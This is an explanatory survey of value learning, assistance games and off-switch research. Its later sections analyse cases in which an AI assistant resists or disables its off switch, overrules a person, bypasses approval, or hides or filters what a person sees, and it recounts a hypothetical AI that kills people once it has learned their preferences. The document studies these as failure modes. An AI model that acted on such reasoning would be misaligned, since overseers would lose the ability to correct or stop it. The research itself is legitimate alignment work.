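# Research programs that kept pursuing ambitious value learning after 2018

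## What is ambitious value learning, and why did most researchers leave it?

Ambitious value learning is the attempt to learn human values well enough that a very capable AI could safely act on the result in any situation. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019), a Cambridge reading group's announcement on Talks.cam, called it the "traditional" agenda of AI safety research. By then much of the field was moving to narrower goals, though several programs kept pursuing it.

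### Utility functions, inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. A reward function scores states or actions step by step. An AI that maximises such a function chooses whatever it expects to bring the highest total, and anything the function omits counts for nothing. Designers often write simple reward functions by hand, sometimes with odd results. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an AI never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it collect points by crashing round in circles (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). A function covering everything people care about is far harder to specify than one for a boat race, so researchers hoped that a machine could learn it from data.

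Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the best-known way to try. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward; IRL starts from an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function that best explains it. The algorithm receives a record of the situations a person faced (s₁, s₂ and so on) and the action the person took in each (a₁, a₂ and so on). In the Bayesian version it then weighs every candidate reward function R like this:

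P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The first factor on the right is how plausible R seemed beforehand. Each of the others is the chance that someone who wanted R would have acted as this person did. Those chances come from a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's actions depend on what they want. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, meaning that people mostly pick the better option and their errors are random. The difficulty, as AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan said in a 2020 interview with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, is that to find out what people are trying to do, "we need to figure out how they're trying to do it."

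Unlike IRL, which learns from people's behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from their judgements of a model's outputs. Raters compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. RLHF became a standard way to train chatbots. It also relies on a simple model of humans, which assumes that raters tend to prefer the answer that is actually better.

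### Where ambitious ends and narrow begins

Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gave the fullest definition of the ambitious version in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). The aim is to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. An AI could then pursue it more capably than people can, making the world better for them than they could themselves. Shah treated this only as a question of definition and allowed unlimited computing power and unlimited data, even data no one could collect, such as the reactions of a person placed in any simulated world with false memories of how they got there, because an approach that failed even under these conditions would also fail in practice.

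Narrow value learning means learning what people want within a limited task or domain. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah distinguishes it from ambitious value learning by the range of situations in which the system behaves well. Learning which food someone likes is very narrow. Learning the same person's life goals and helping with them over decades is much more general, and a system that behaves well on all possible inputs has more or less achieved ambitious value learning. RLHF is usually narrow in this sense, but a system trained with it can still exceed human skill, because a rater can often recognise a good result without being able to produce it.

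Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes the two by the depth of the goals learned. An ambitious learner learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes; if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow learner learns the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Shah's definition of narrow value learning also includes a robot that copies a person's movements without inferring any goals. A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that Christiano's definition would exclude this robot, and Shah replied that the two definitions were different ways of pointing at the same thing. For most purposes they are, since a learner that must handle every situation will need the long-term preferences too.

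### Why behaviour cannot settle what a person wants

Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* isolates the central difficulty. He considered it a wide-open problem to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets an AI copy them. To do better than the person, the AI must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and an accurate model predicts the mistakes without identifying them as mistakes.

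Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Mindermann showed that a machine cannot learn a person's mistakes and values together from behaviour alone. They split a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's rationality, bias and habit. Together they produce the policy π, the full rule for what the person does in each situation, so that p(R) = π. In their set-up, the learner already knows π perfectly and must infer p and R from it.

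Consider a man who always takes a second helping at dinner.

| How he chooses | Reward for taking it | Reward for declining | What he does | What he would want from an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally: he picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Takes it | More food |
| In a perfectly self-defeating way: he picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Takes it | Less food |
| By pure habit: reward plays no part | 0 | 0 | Takes it | Nothing either way |

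Watching more dinners would not help, because the three accounts predict the same act at every one. In fact, any reward function is compatible with the man's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and always takes the food. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy for a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the AI follows, there is a reward function compatible with everything the man has done on which the AI's regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have on any reward function.

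Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. Running the planner on the reward must produce the man's policy, so no pair that fits him can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the three accounts in the table need only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The habit planner just repeats the policy. The rational account gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and the self-defeating account puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. Adding the same minus signs to the true explanation gives another that fits the behavior and is about as simple, so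 we cannot even distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

Most people would instead say that the man would like to eat less but gives in when the dish is in front of him. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations like this are longer than the empty ones, because they have to include how strong each weakness is, in whom and when. In experiments on anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that too. People's views of what counts as irrational also differ across cultures and change from one hour to the next.

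This last step is a conjecture with qualitative support. The earlier steps depend on the choice of a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggests that the simplicity penalties of practical machine learning would fail too. A commenter there thought the result was too easy to escape. The commenter had picked up a knife one morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing anybody, and considered this enough reason to reject the self-defeating reading. Armstrong answered that any particular wrong reward function is easy to rule out, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one.

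The commenter's argument works, but it assumes that people generally want what they choose, and that assumption did not come from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They think people must share a set of such assumptions, because people infer one another's wishes fairly well every day. Their result does not rule out an AI learning human values once someone has supplied those assumptions, and Armstrong later tried to write them down.

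### The turn of 2018

Shah collected the arguments against ambitious value learning in *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts by several researchers that began in late 2018. His own view was that ambitious value learning is "difficult and probably not what we should be aiming ..." Any human model simple enough to write down is somewhat wrong, so the obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, writing the assumptions in by hand, introduces errors. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans simulated a woman called Alice who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. An algorithm that modelled Alice as a rational agent with random lapses was very confident after six days that she did not care about the task. An algorithm that allowed for procrastination never reached that conclusion. Adding more psychology improves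 the models, but Skalse and Abate (2024) hold in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a model free of all such error will never be realistic. The remaining errors matter more under strong optimisation, which drives towards extremes. In a later talk, Shah gave the example of basketball players, whom teams select for height and who are mostly far taller than the average American man. An AI that strongly optimises a slightly wrong utility function will likewise end up in unusual situations, where nobody has checked the function against what people want.

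Researchers also argued that safety might not require a correct utility function at all. The argument for needing one had assumed that any very capable AI would act to maximise some utility function. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) explains why the mathematics usually cited for this does not prove that an AI will pursue goals in the dangerous sense. Many researchers turned to intent alignment, which asks that an AI try to do what its operator wants even if it sometimes guesses wrong, and to corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Others worked on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, either by breaking hard questions into parts that AI assistants help to answer (iterated amplification) or by having two AIs argue before a human judge (debate). Christiano had already argued for narrow learning as part of such a plan. An AI that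 had robustly learned what it means for its user to stay in control could gather knowledge and resources on the user's behalf, and the user could put off the hardest questions about value.

### The programs that went on, and whether they count

At CHAI, Stuart Russell and colleagues kept developing assistance games, in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Armstrong published an agenda in 2019 for building a utility function out of a person's partial preferences, which are their mental comparisons between situations that differ in one respect. He then moved to concept extrapolation, the problem of safely extending a concept or goal beyond the narrow setting in which an AI learned it. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he placed this problem at "the very center" of alignment. A few people working independently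 tried to define human values formally. *New year, new research agenda post* (2022) sets out a plan for modelling humans in a way that reveals their preferences, including preferences about how to be modelled, and describes that aim as mostly parallel to ambitious value learning. The moral graph, which came later, is a network of short written statements of what people attend to when they choose well, with links that record which value participants judged wiser in which context.

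It is disputed whether assistance games belong on this list. Shah, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), says that CHAI's main idea, keeping the AI uncertain about the reward, is typically not aimed at finding a utility function that is safe to maximise. Once the AI has learned all it can, it averages over the remaining possibilities and maximises the result, and every earlier problem returns. A commenter adds that the AI in an assistance game need not maximise any function written inside it, since the human and the AI pursue the reward together. But the hope behind the approach is that the AI ends up aligned with the person's true utility function. Shah's review explains that this requires the truth to be among the AI's initial hypotheses and the human model to be correct, which is as much as ambitious value learning requires. Shah's talk does class assistance games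 as value learning, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because the talk uses the term so broadly that it would include a robot that has learned to clean a room.

The status of the moral graph is disputed for a different reason. It collects what people value in many kinds of situations to guide general-purpose models, which is a wider aim than learning one task. But it does not produce a utility function, and it contains only participants' judgements about the contexts they were shown. A very capable AI would still need some rule for extending those judgements to situations that no participant had considered.

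## What is an assistance game?

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it, so the assistant has to find out while helping. Research on assistance games is the oldest of the programs that continued after 2018.

### Origins

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that can see everything a person does but not the person's goal. The person might be cooking one of several dishes, or looking through folders for the right place to save a file. An earlier conference paper by the same four researchers mentioned helping people with dementia as a possible use. The 2014 paper calls the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task done in steps, where each action earns some reward and changes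 the state of the world. In both papers, the person is part of the environment. A fixed rule gives the probability of each action for each goal, and the person has no reason to act differently for the assistant's benefit.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made the person a player as well. *Post mortem ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes the naive plan that this work was meant to improve on: run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in copying a reward function from behaviour. The first is that a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should be fetching coffee for them. Defining the robot's objective as the person's reward easily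 fixes this. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as though no one were learning from them. But someone who wants a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot would do better to ask what the buttons are for. The IRL framework doesn't allow for this kind of teaching and asking.

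Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, built a general proposal for AI around the same idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles, which are roughly these:

1. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
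3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

Russell presents assistance games, the newer name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), as the precise version of these principles. He also argues that a machine's uncertainty about human preferences gives it a reason to let people switch it off.

### The formal game

The game defined by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has these parts:

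- **States, S.** These are the ways the world can be, such as what is on the kitchen counter.
- **Two sets of actions, Aᴴ and Aᴬ.** The human chooses from one and the assistant from the other.
- **A transition rule, T.** Given the current state and both actions, it gives the probability of each possible next state.
- **Reward parameters, Θ.** Each θ in this set is one possible account of what the person wants. It could be the kind of pie someone would like or, in a coding task, the tests a program has to pass. Only the human sees the true θ.
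- **A shared reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ).** It gives both players the same number at each step.
- **A starting distribution, P₀.** It gives the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know it, and it serves as the assistant's initial belief.
- **A discount factor, γ.** This number between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

At every step the two players see the state, act, and observe each other's actions. The human's policy πᴴ can depend on θ, while the assistant's policy πᴬ can depend only on what has happened so far. The score of a pair of policies is their joint expected return:

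J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[R(s₁, aᴴ₁, aᴬ₁; θ) + γR(s₂, aᴴ₂, aᴬ₂; θ) + γ²R(s₃, aᴴ₃, aᴬ₃; θ) + …]

E stands for the average over everything uncertain, including θ. The formula contains no bonus for teaching or learning, so both happen only because they raise the shared reward.

The basic game makes the strong assumptions that the human knows θ exactly and that θ never changes. Russell mentions variants with imperfectly rational humans, humans who do not know their own preferences, and multiple humans, but he considers how to weigh different people's interests an open problem.

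### Why the assistant's problem is hard to compute

If the human's policy is fixed and the assistant knows it, the assistant is the only decision-maker left. It can treat the human as part of the world, with behaviour that depends on a hidden fact, θ. Each human action is then evidence about θ, which the assistant uses to update its beliefs as in Bayesian IRL.

A problem of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a step-by-step task in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state. Its optimal policy is the assistant's best response to that human, whose policy serves as the human model.

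POMDPs are hard because the best action depends on the assistant's beliefs as well as on the state. A planner has to consider what it might believe after each possible sequence of future actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. Fern and colleagues proved that the hidden-goal version is PSPACE-complete even if actions have no random effects, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But their proof uses a strange case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They also showed that in a restricted game, where help never hurts and the person always accepts useful help, a simple assistant that does not plan far ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal from the start.

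Finding the best pair of policies involves two decision-makers with different information, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this problem also reduces to a single POMDP, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. The assistant can forget the history of the game as long as it remembers its current belief about θ. But the planner has to choose a human action for every possible θ at once, so the number of options grows exponentially with the size of Θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor without losing the optimal solution, though the remaining POMDP still took a lot of computation to solve.

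Even much simpler games have a computational limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many short rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference and acts, and the assistant then responds to the action. The paper presents efficient algorithms that, over enough rounds, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could efficiently solve a great many problems that appear hard.

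### Asking before acting

A small example shows what the assistant gains from being uncertain. The assistant is choosing between two actions. Each is right for one of two possible goals, which have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The right action scores 1 and the wrong one scores -1. Asking the person lowers the score by 0.1, and the person always answers correctly.

- Acting at once on the likelier goal is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.
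- Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Guessing is better only if the penalty for asking is more than 0.8. In general, if the likelier goal has probability p, a guess is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant should ask whenever the penalty is less than 2(1 − p). With a penalty of 0.1, it should stop asking once it is more than 95% sure. The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answers are. If they are right 90% of the time, asking first is worth 0.7 with the same 0.1 penalty. If they are right only 60% of the time, they are worthless, because even an answer naming the less likely goal would only make the two goals equally likely.

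If the assistant could not ask or learn anything more, it would take its 0.2. Russell accepts that uncertainty changes the assistant's behaviour only if it can still get evidence about the person's preferences.

### Learning and acting in one policy

Shah, Freire and colleagues compared assistance with reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants, and a separate module uses that estimate, which may still be uncertain, to maximise expected reward. IRL normally works this way. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns what the person wants and acts on it.

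A reward learner could handle the example above by asking its question in the first phase. It does worse when learning and acting have to alternate. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot be reached. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies have the same crust. Its best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and then finish the pie. A reward learner cannot form this plan because it cannot ask questions once it has begun to act, so it must either do nothing until Alice gets home or guess.

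The plan delays the step that would be hard to undo. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a general version of this situation, an assistance game in which the assistant is sure to learn the true reward function later. Until then, its best policy balances expected reward against its ability to serve the other reward functions that might turn out to be true.

An assistant that plans its own actions can also tell which questions are worth asking. Shah imagined a household robot that asks its owner when they like to eat dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer would tell the robot something about θ, so a module built only to learn θ has reason to ask all three. An assistant can leave the last question until aliens look likely. This departs from ambitious value learning as Shah defined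 it in 2018, because the assistant never has to learn most of θ, even though θ may cover everything people care about.

A robot in an assistance game can also learn from what people do around it. If someone starts collecting the ingredients for a pie, the robot can get out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner would watch the person make the whole pie and help the next time.

Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all the communication comes before all the action. A perfect assistant can therefore do at least as well as a perfect reward learner. But this compares ideal solutions, and Shah said that the paper does not deal with how to reach them in practice. The comparison also concerns what a finished system does, not how it is trained, so developers could use RLHF to train a system that behaves like an assistant in this sense. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw,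 Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary RLHF discourages this behavior, because raters score single responses and a clarifying question seldom scores as well as a confident answer. They trained an assistant on a much larger game, set in Minecraft, to show that an alternative was workable.

### People who teach

So far the human's policy has been fixed, but a person who knows the assistant is learning has a reason to change that policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

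Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better. An expert who ignores the robot would make two staples. The robot would learn from this only that the expert prefers staples, perhaps strongly, so it would make 90 of them. A person who instead makes one of each gives up a little reward now but shows the robot that the two are worth about the same.

| | Person makes | Reward | Robot makes | Reward | Total |
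|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as an expert | 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| Teaching | 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each always leads to 51. The person therefore does better by making one of each, which teaches the robot, whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The person benefits from teaching even if the robot assumes that it is watching an expert.

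Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a robot learning from demonstrations on a grid where some areas gave more reward than others. One demonstrator, the expert, went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The other, the teacher, also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that learned from the teacher did better on every measure. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

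A robot can learn more from a human's teaching if it expects to be taught. In Malik and colleagues' larger games, the human's best policy included teaching, and a robot that interpreted the actions as teaching obtained more reward for the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example where the outcome depends on whether the robot expects teaching. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks and have stacked two so far. If the goal is an L, they need one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. If the goal is the other shape, the next block has to go at the side.

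The robot gives the other shape a probability of one in four, and the person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it expects this move from everyone who wants the other shape and from half of those who want the L. The move therefore raises the probability of the other shape only to 0.4, and the robot finishes the L. If the other shape starts with a probability below one third, no move by the person will stop this robot from building an L. A robot that expects the person to teach it concludes that the person wants the other shape, because someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, where only the L needs one.

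Some researchers distrust this way of reading people because it depends more heavily on whether they mean to teach. In the block example, suppose that three-quarters of people want the L and choose between top and side at random, without thinking about the robot. A robot that always builds the L is right 75% of the time. One that takes every side block as a signal is right only 62.5% of the time, because it builds the wrong shape for half of the people who want the L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot gives people more control over the result whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block example, a person can get either shape, but only someone who knows how the robot will interpret each move can use that control.

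## Will an assistant that is unsure of our goals let itself be switched off?

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can achieve very little once it is off. Russell's claim that uncertainty about our goals can remove this reason comes from a small assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their main proof assumes that the person never makes mistakes, that there is only one decision, and that the assistant has no other way to find out what the person wants. Most of the later debate is about what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

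### The off-switch game

An assistant is considering one action, such as selling some of a person's shares. The action's value to the person is U, which the person knows and the assistant does not. A negative U means that the action would do harm. The assistant has three options:

- **Act at once, bypassing the person.** On average this is worth E[U].
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Propose the action and wait.** A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the off switch if U is negative. The result is U or 0, whichever is larger, so on average waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

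Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The same is true of their averages, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose that U is +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4.

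The difference of 2.0 is the average harm the person prevents by pressing the switch. The assistant benefits from the switch only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning might trip the switch at random, the assistant would do better to disable it.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e, or 2.4 − 4.4e. This falls below 0.4, the value of acting, once e passes about 45%, so even a person who did little better than a coin toss would be worth asking. A more confident assistant would stop waiting for the person's answer at a much lower error rate.

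| Probability that U is +4 | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 95% | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% |

Sometimes the assistant should overrule the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the human is not fully rational, an assistant will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty alone is not enough, because an assistant that is 95% sure would still overrule someone who is wrong one time in ten.

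Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that exaggerating the assistant's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve this by making the assistant as unsure as possible. It is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence.

### More rounds and costly questions

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, extended the game to 100 rounds and gave the assistant two possible actions. If the person orders a shutdown after the first proposal, the assistant learns that the proposed action is harmful. But switching off would give up 99 rounds in which the other action might be useful, so the assistant does better to ignore the order, skip its turn and propose the other action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by also letting the person answer "wait". A rational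 person who still orders a shutdown must think that the assistant has nothing better to offer.

Longer games also make human error more likely, because the person may have to judge plans with many steps. The assistant could ask for approval of one small step at a time, but then it might ask whether to shut down before picking up each mug. Every question takes the person's time, so an assistant that is confident enough will act without asking, as in the earlier example with a penalty for questions. A commenter also doubted that people can safely judge small steps, since a person asked to approve single bits sent over the internet could not tell what the bits would do.

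Freedman and Gleave consider these failures fairly mild. The assistants in their examples usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the person has just rejected.

### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the assistant can learn about U only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference and considers it a fundamental flaw in using uncertainty to keep an AI under control.

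Suppose the assistant in the numerical example could learn U by reading the person's messages. It could disable the switch, read the messages and then act only if U is positive. This would be worth 2.4, the same as deferring to someone who never errs, whereas deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time is worth only 1.96. The assistant therefore has a reason to disable the switch while it is still unsure, because it expects to know more later.

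If the assistant learns U, the person loses nothing, because it will act only when the action is good for them. The danger is that it learns something else. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about which colour that is. When people try to shut it down, they point out that they know the colour and it does not. The AI asks them what it is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

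Yudkowsky argues that an AI's uncertainty about our goals won't keep it from resisting when people need to switch it off. If designers find a rule by which an AI correctly learns what people want, no one will need to switch it off, but if the rule is wrong, the AI will learn the wrong goal and have a reason to resist.

Russell replied in the same post that a procedure for learning values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than human values, but said that this does not make an AI easier to shut down. Russell also maintained that the AI would let itself be switched off, because it would start with a weak prior (an initial belief that rules out very little) and become more certain only gradually. It would have a reason to defer as long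 as real uncertainty remained.

The trouble with this reply is that an assistant can become confident from evidence for bad reasons. Suppose it starts out 60% sure that U is +4, and that according to its model of the person, each of several actions is twice as likely if U is +4 as if U is −5. After observing four such actions, it is 96% sure, and it will overrule anyone who errs more than about 5% of the time. If its model is right, this confidence is justified, and the person is better off on average. But if the person did all four things out of habit, those actions are not evidence about U. Starting out only 10% sure would just delay the mistake, because eight such observations would make the assistant 97% sure.

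Designers cannot solve this by telling the assistant that behaviour reveals nothing about what people want, because pressing the off switch is also behaviour, and the assistant would learn nothing from it. Russell's reply works if the assistant has a good model of humans and its prior includes the truth. Otherwise, it holds only until misleading evidence makes the assistant confident.

### Mistakes the assistant does not know it could make

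*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies an assistant that is uncertain about the person's goals but not about a part of its own program that may contain an error. The assistant can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the assistant value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead.

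The faulty assistant values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of games the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These games lower the average result by 2.5, which makes it negative however well the person plays. An off switch does not help, because the faulty assistant calculates no benefit from obeying. Even learning θ exactly would not help, because the assistant prefers the risky action either way.

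The earlier theorems do not apply here because they assume that the assistant starts with a correct prior and updates its beliefs correctly. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure. To be safe, the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything its designers might have got wrong, and no practical system can reason about every possible world and set of values.

Carey then made the assistant obey every shutdown order, whatever it believed. The person could now ask for the safe action and shut the assistant down if it took the risky one, which gave an average result of 0.9. But when Carey let the assistant take a route on which the person could not use the switch, the faulty version took it. Giving the assistant a large reward for shutting down made even a working assistant shut down when it should have been helping. A reward just large enough to replace what it would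 lose by shutting down worked only if avoiding the switch slightly reduced its reward. Carey concluded that researchers should look for systems that accept shutdown as long as one small, verified component works.

Some newer proposals do not rely on uncertainty about human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts changes made through approved channels. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI five utility functions in strict order of priority. Deference comes first, keeping the off switch accessible comes second, and the AI's task comes last. Nayebi proves that this AI is corrigible in a single round even when it and the person have different information.

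### When the two sides see different things

That difference matters because the original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. It can tell whether the code is legacy or modern but does not know whether the person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The person knows the version but cannot see the code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

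| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. This is the best they can do, so even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person will sometimes bypass the switch.

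Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if it has no relevant information that the person lacks, or if it can pass on everything it sees. Otherwise, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example with three operating systems, the assistant always asked when the person knew only the first digit of the version number. When the person knew the full number, the best plan was for the assistant to run one of the two types of code without asking. In other examples, letting the assistant send one more kind of message also made it defer less.

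These results assume a single round, a rational person, and that asking questions doesn't lower the payoff. They show that such cases exist but don't establish that they are common. In these examples, an assistant that bypasses the person increases their shared payoff by definition. Garber and colleagues still consider this a concern because a payoff function may leave out things the person cares about.

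An assistant can also affect what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, looked for cases in which an assistant with the person's own goals would give them less information, even though it could give them more without changing anything else. They found three reasons to do so:

- **To share what it knows.** A person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with their system. If it cannot tell them, its best option is to hide the incompatible versions. It has no need to do this if it can send messages freely and the person understands them.
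- **To find out what the person wants.** Someone choosing between two similar computers reveals only a minor preference. By making one of them look like a different type, the assistant can learn which type they prefer and use this in a later decision. This reason depends on the person simply picking their favourite, and it disappears if the two can communicate freely in both directions.
- **To prevent mistakes.** A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. If people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, the summary can be more useful. With the error rates that Emmons and colleagues assume, it leads to an average result of about 3.93, against 3.86 for the manual.

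Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. Someone who knows the assistant hides incompatible software even learns something from the shorter list. But someone who doesn't know the policy may think they have seen everything when deciding whether to intervene.

### Corrigible assistance in one round

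Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use "corrigible" in a different sense. Their game has no off switch, and they call an assistant corrigible if the person can steer it towards any of the possible goals, whatever it believed at first. An assistant that assumes the person is ignoring it can fail this test. In the earlier block-building example, the person's next move can raise such an assistant's probability for the less likely shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it thinks the person is.

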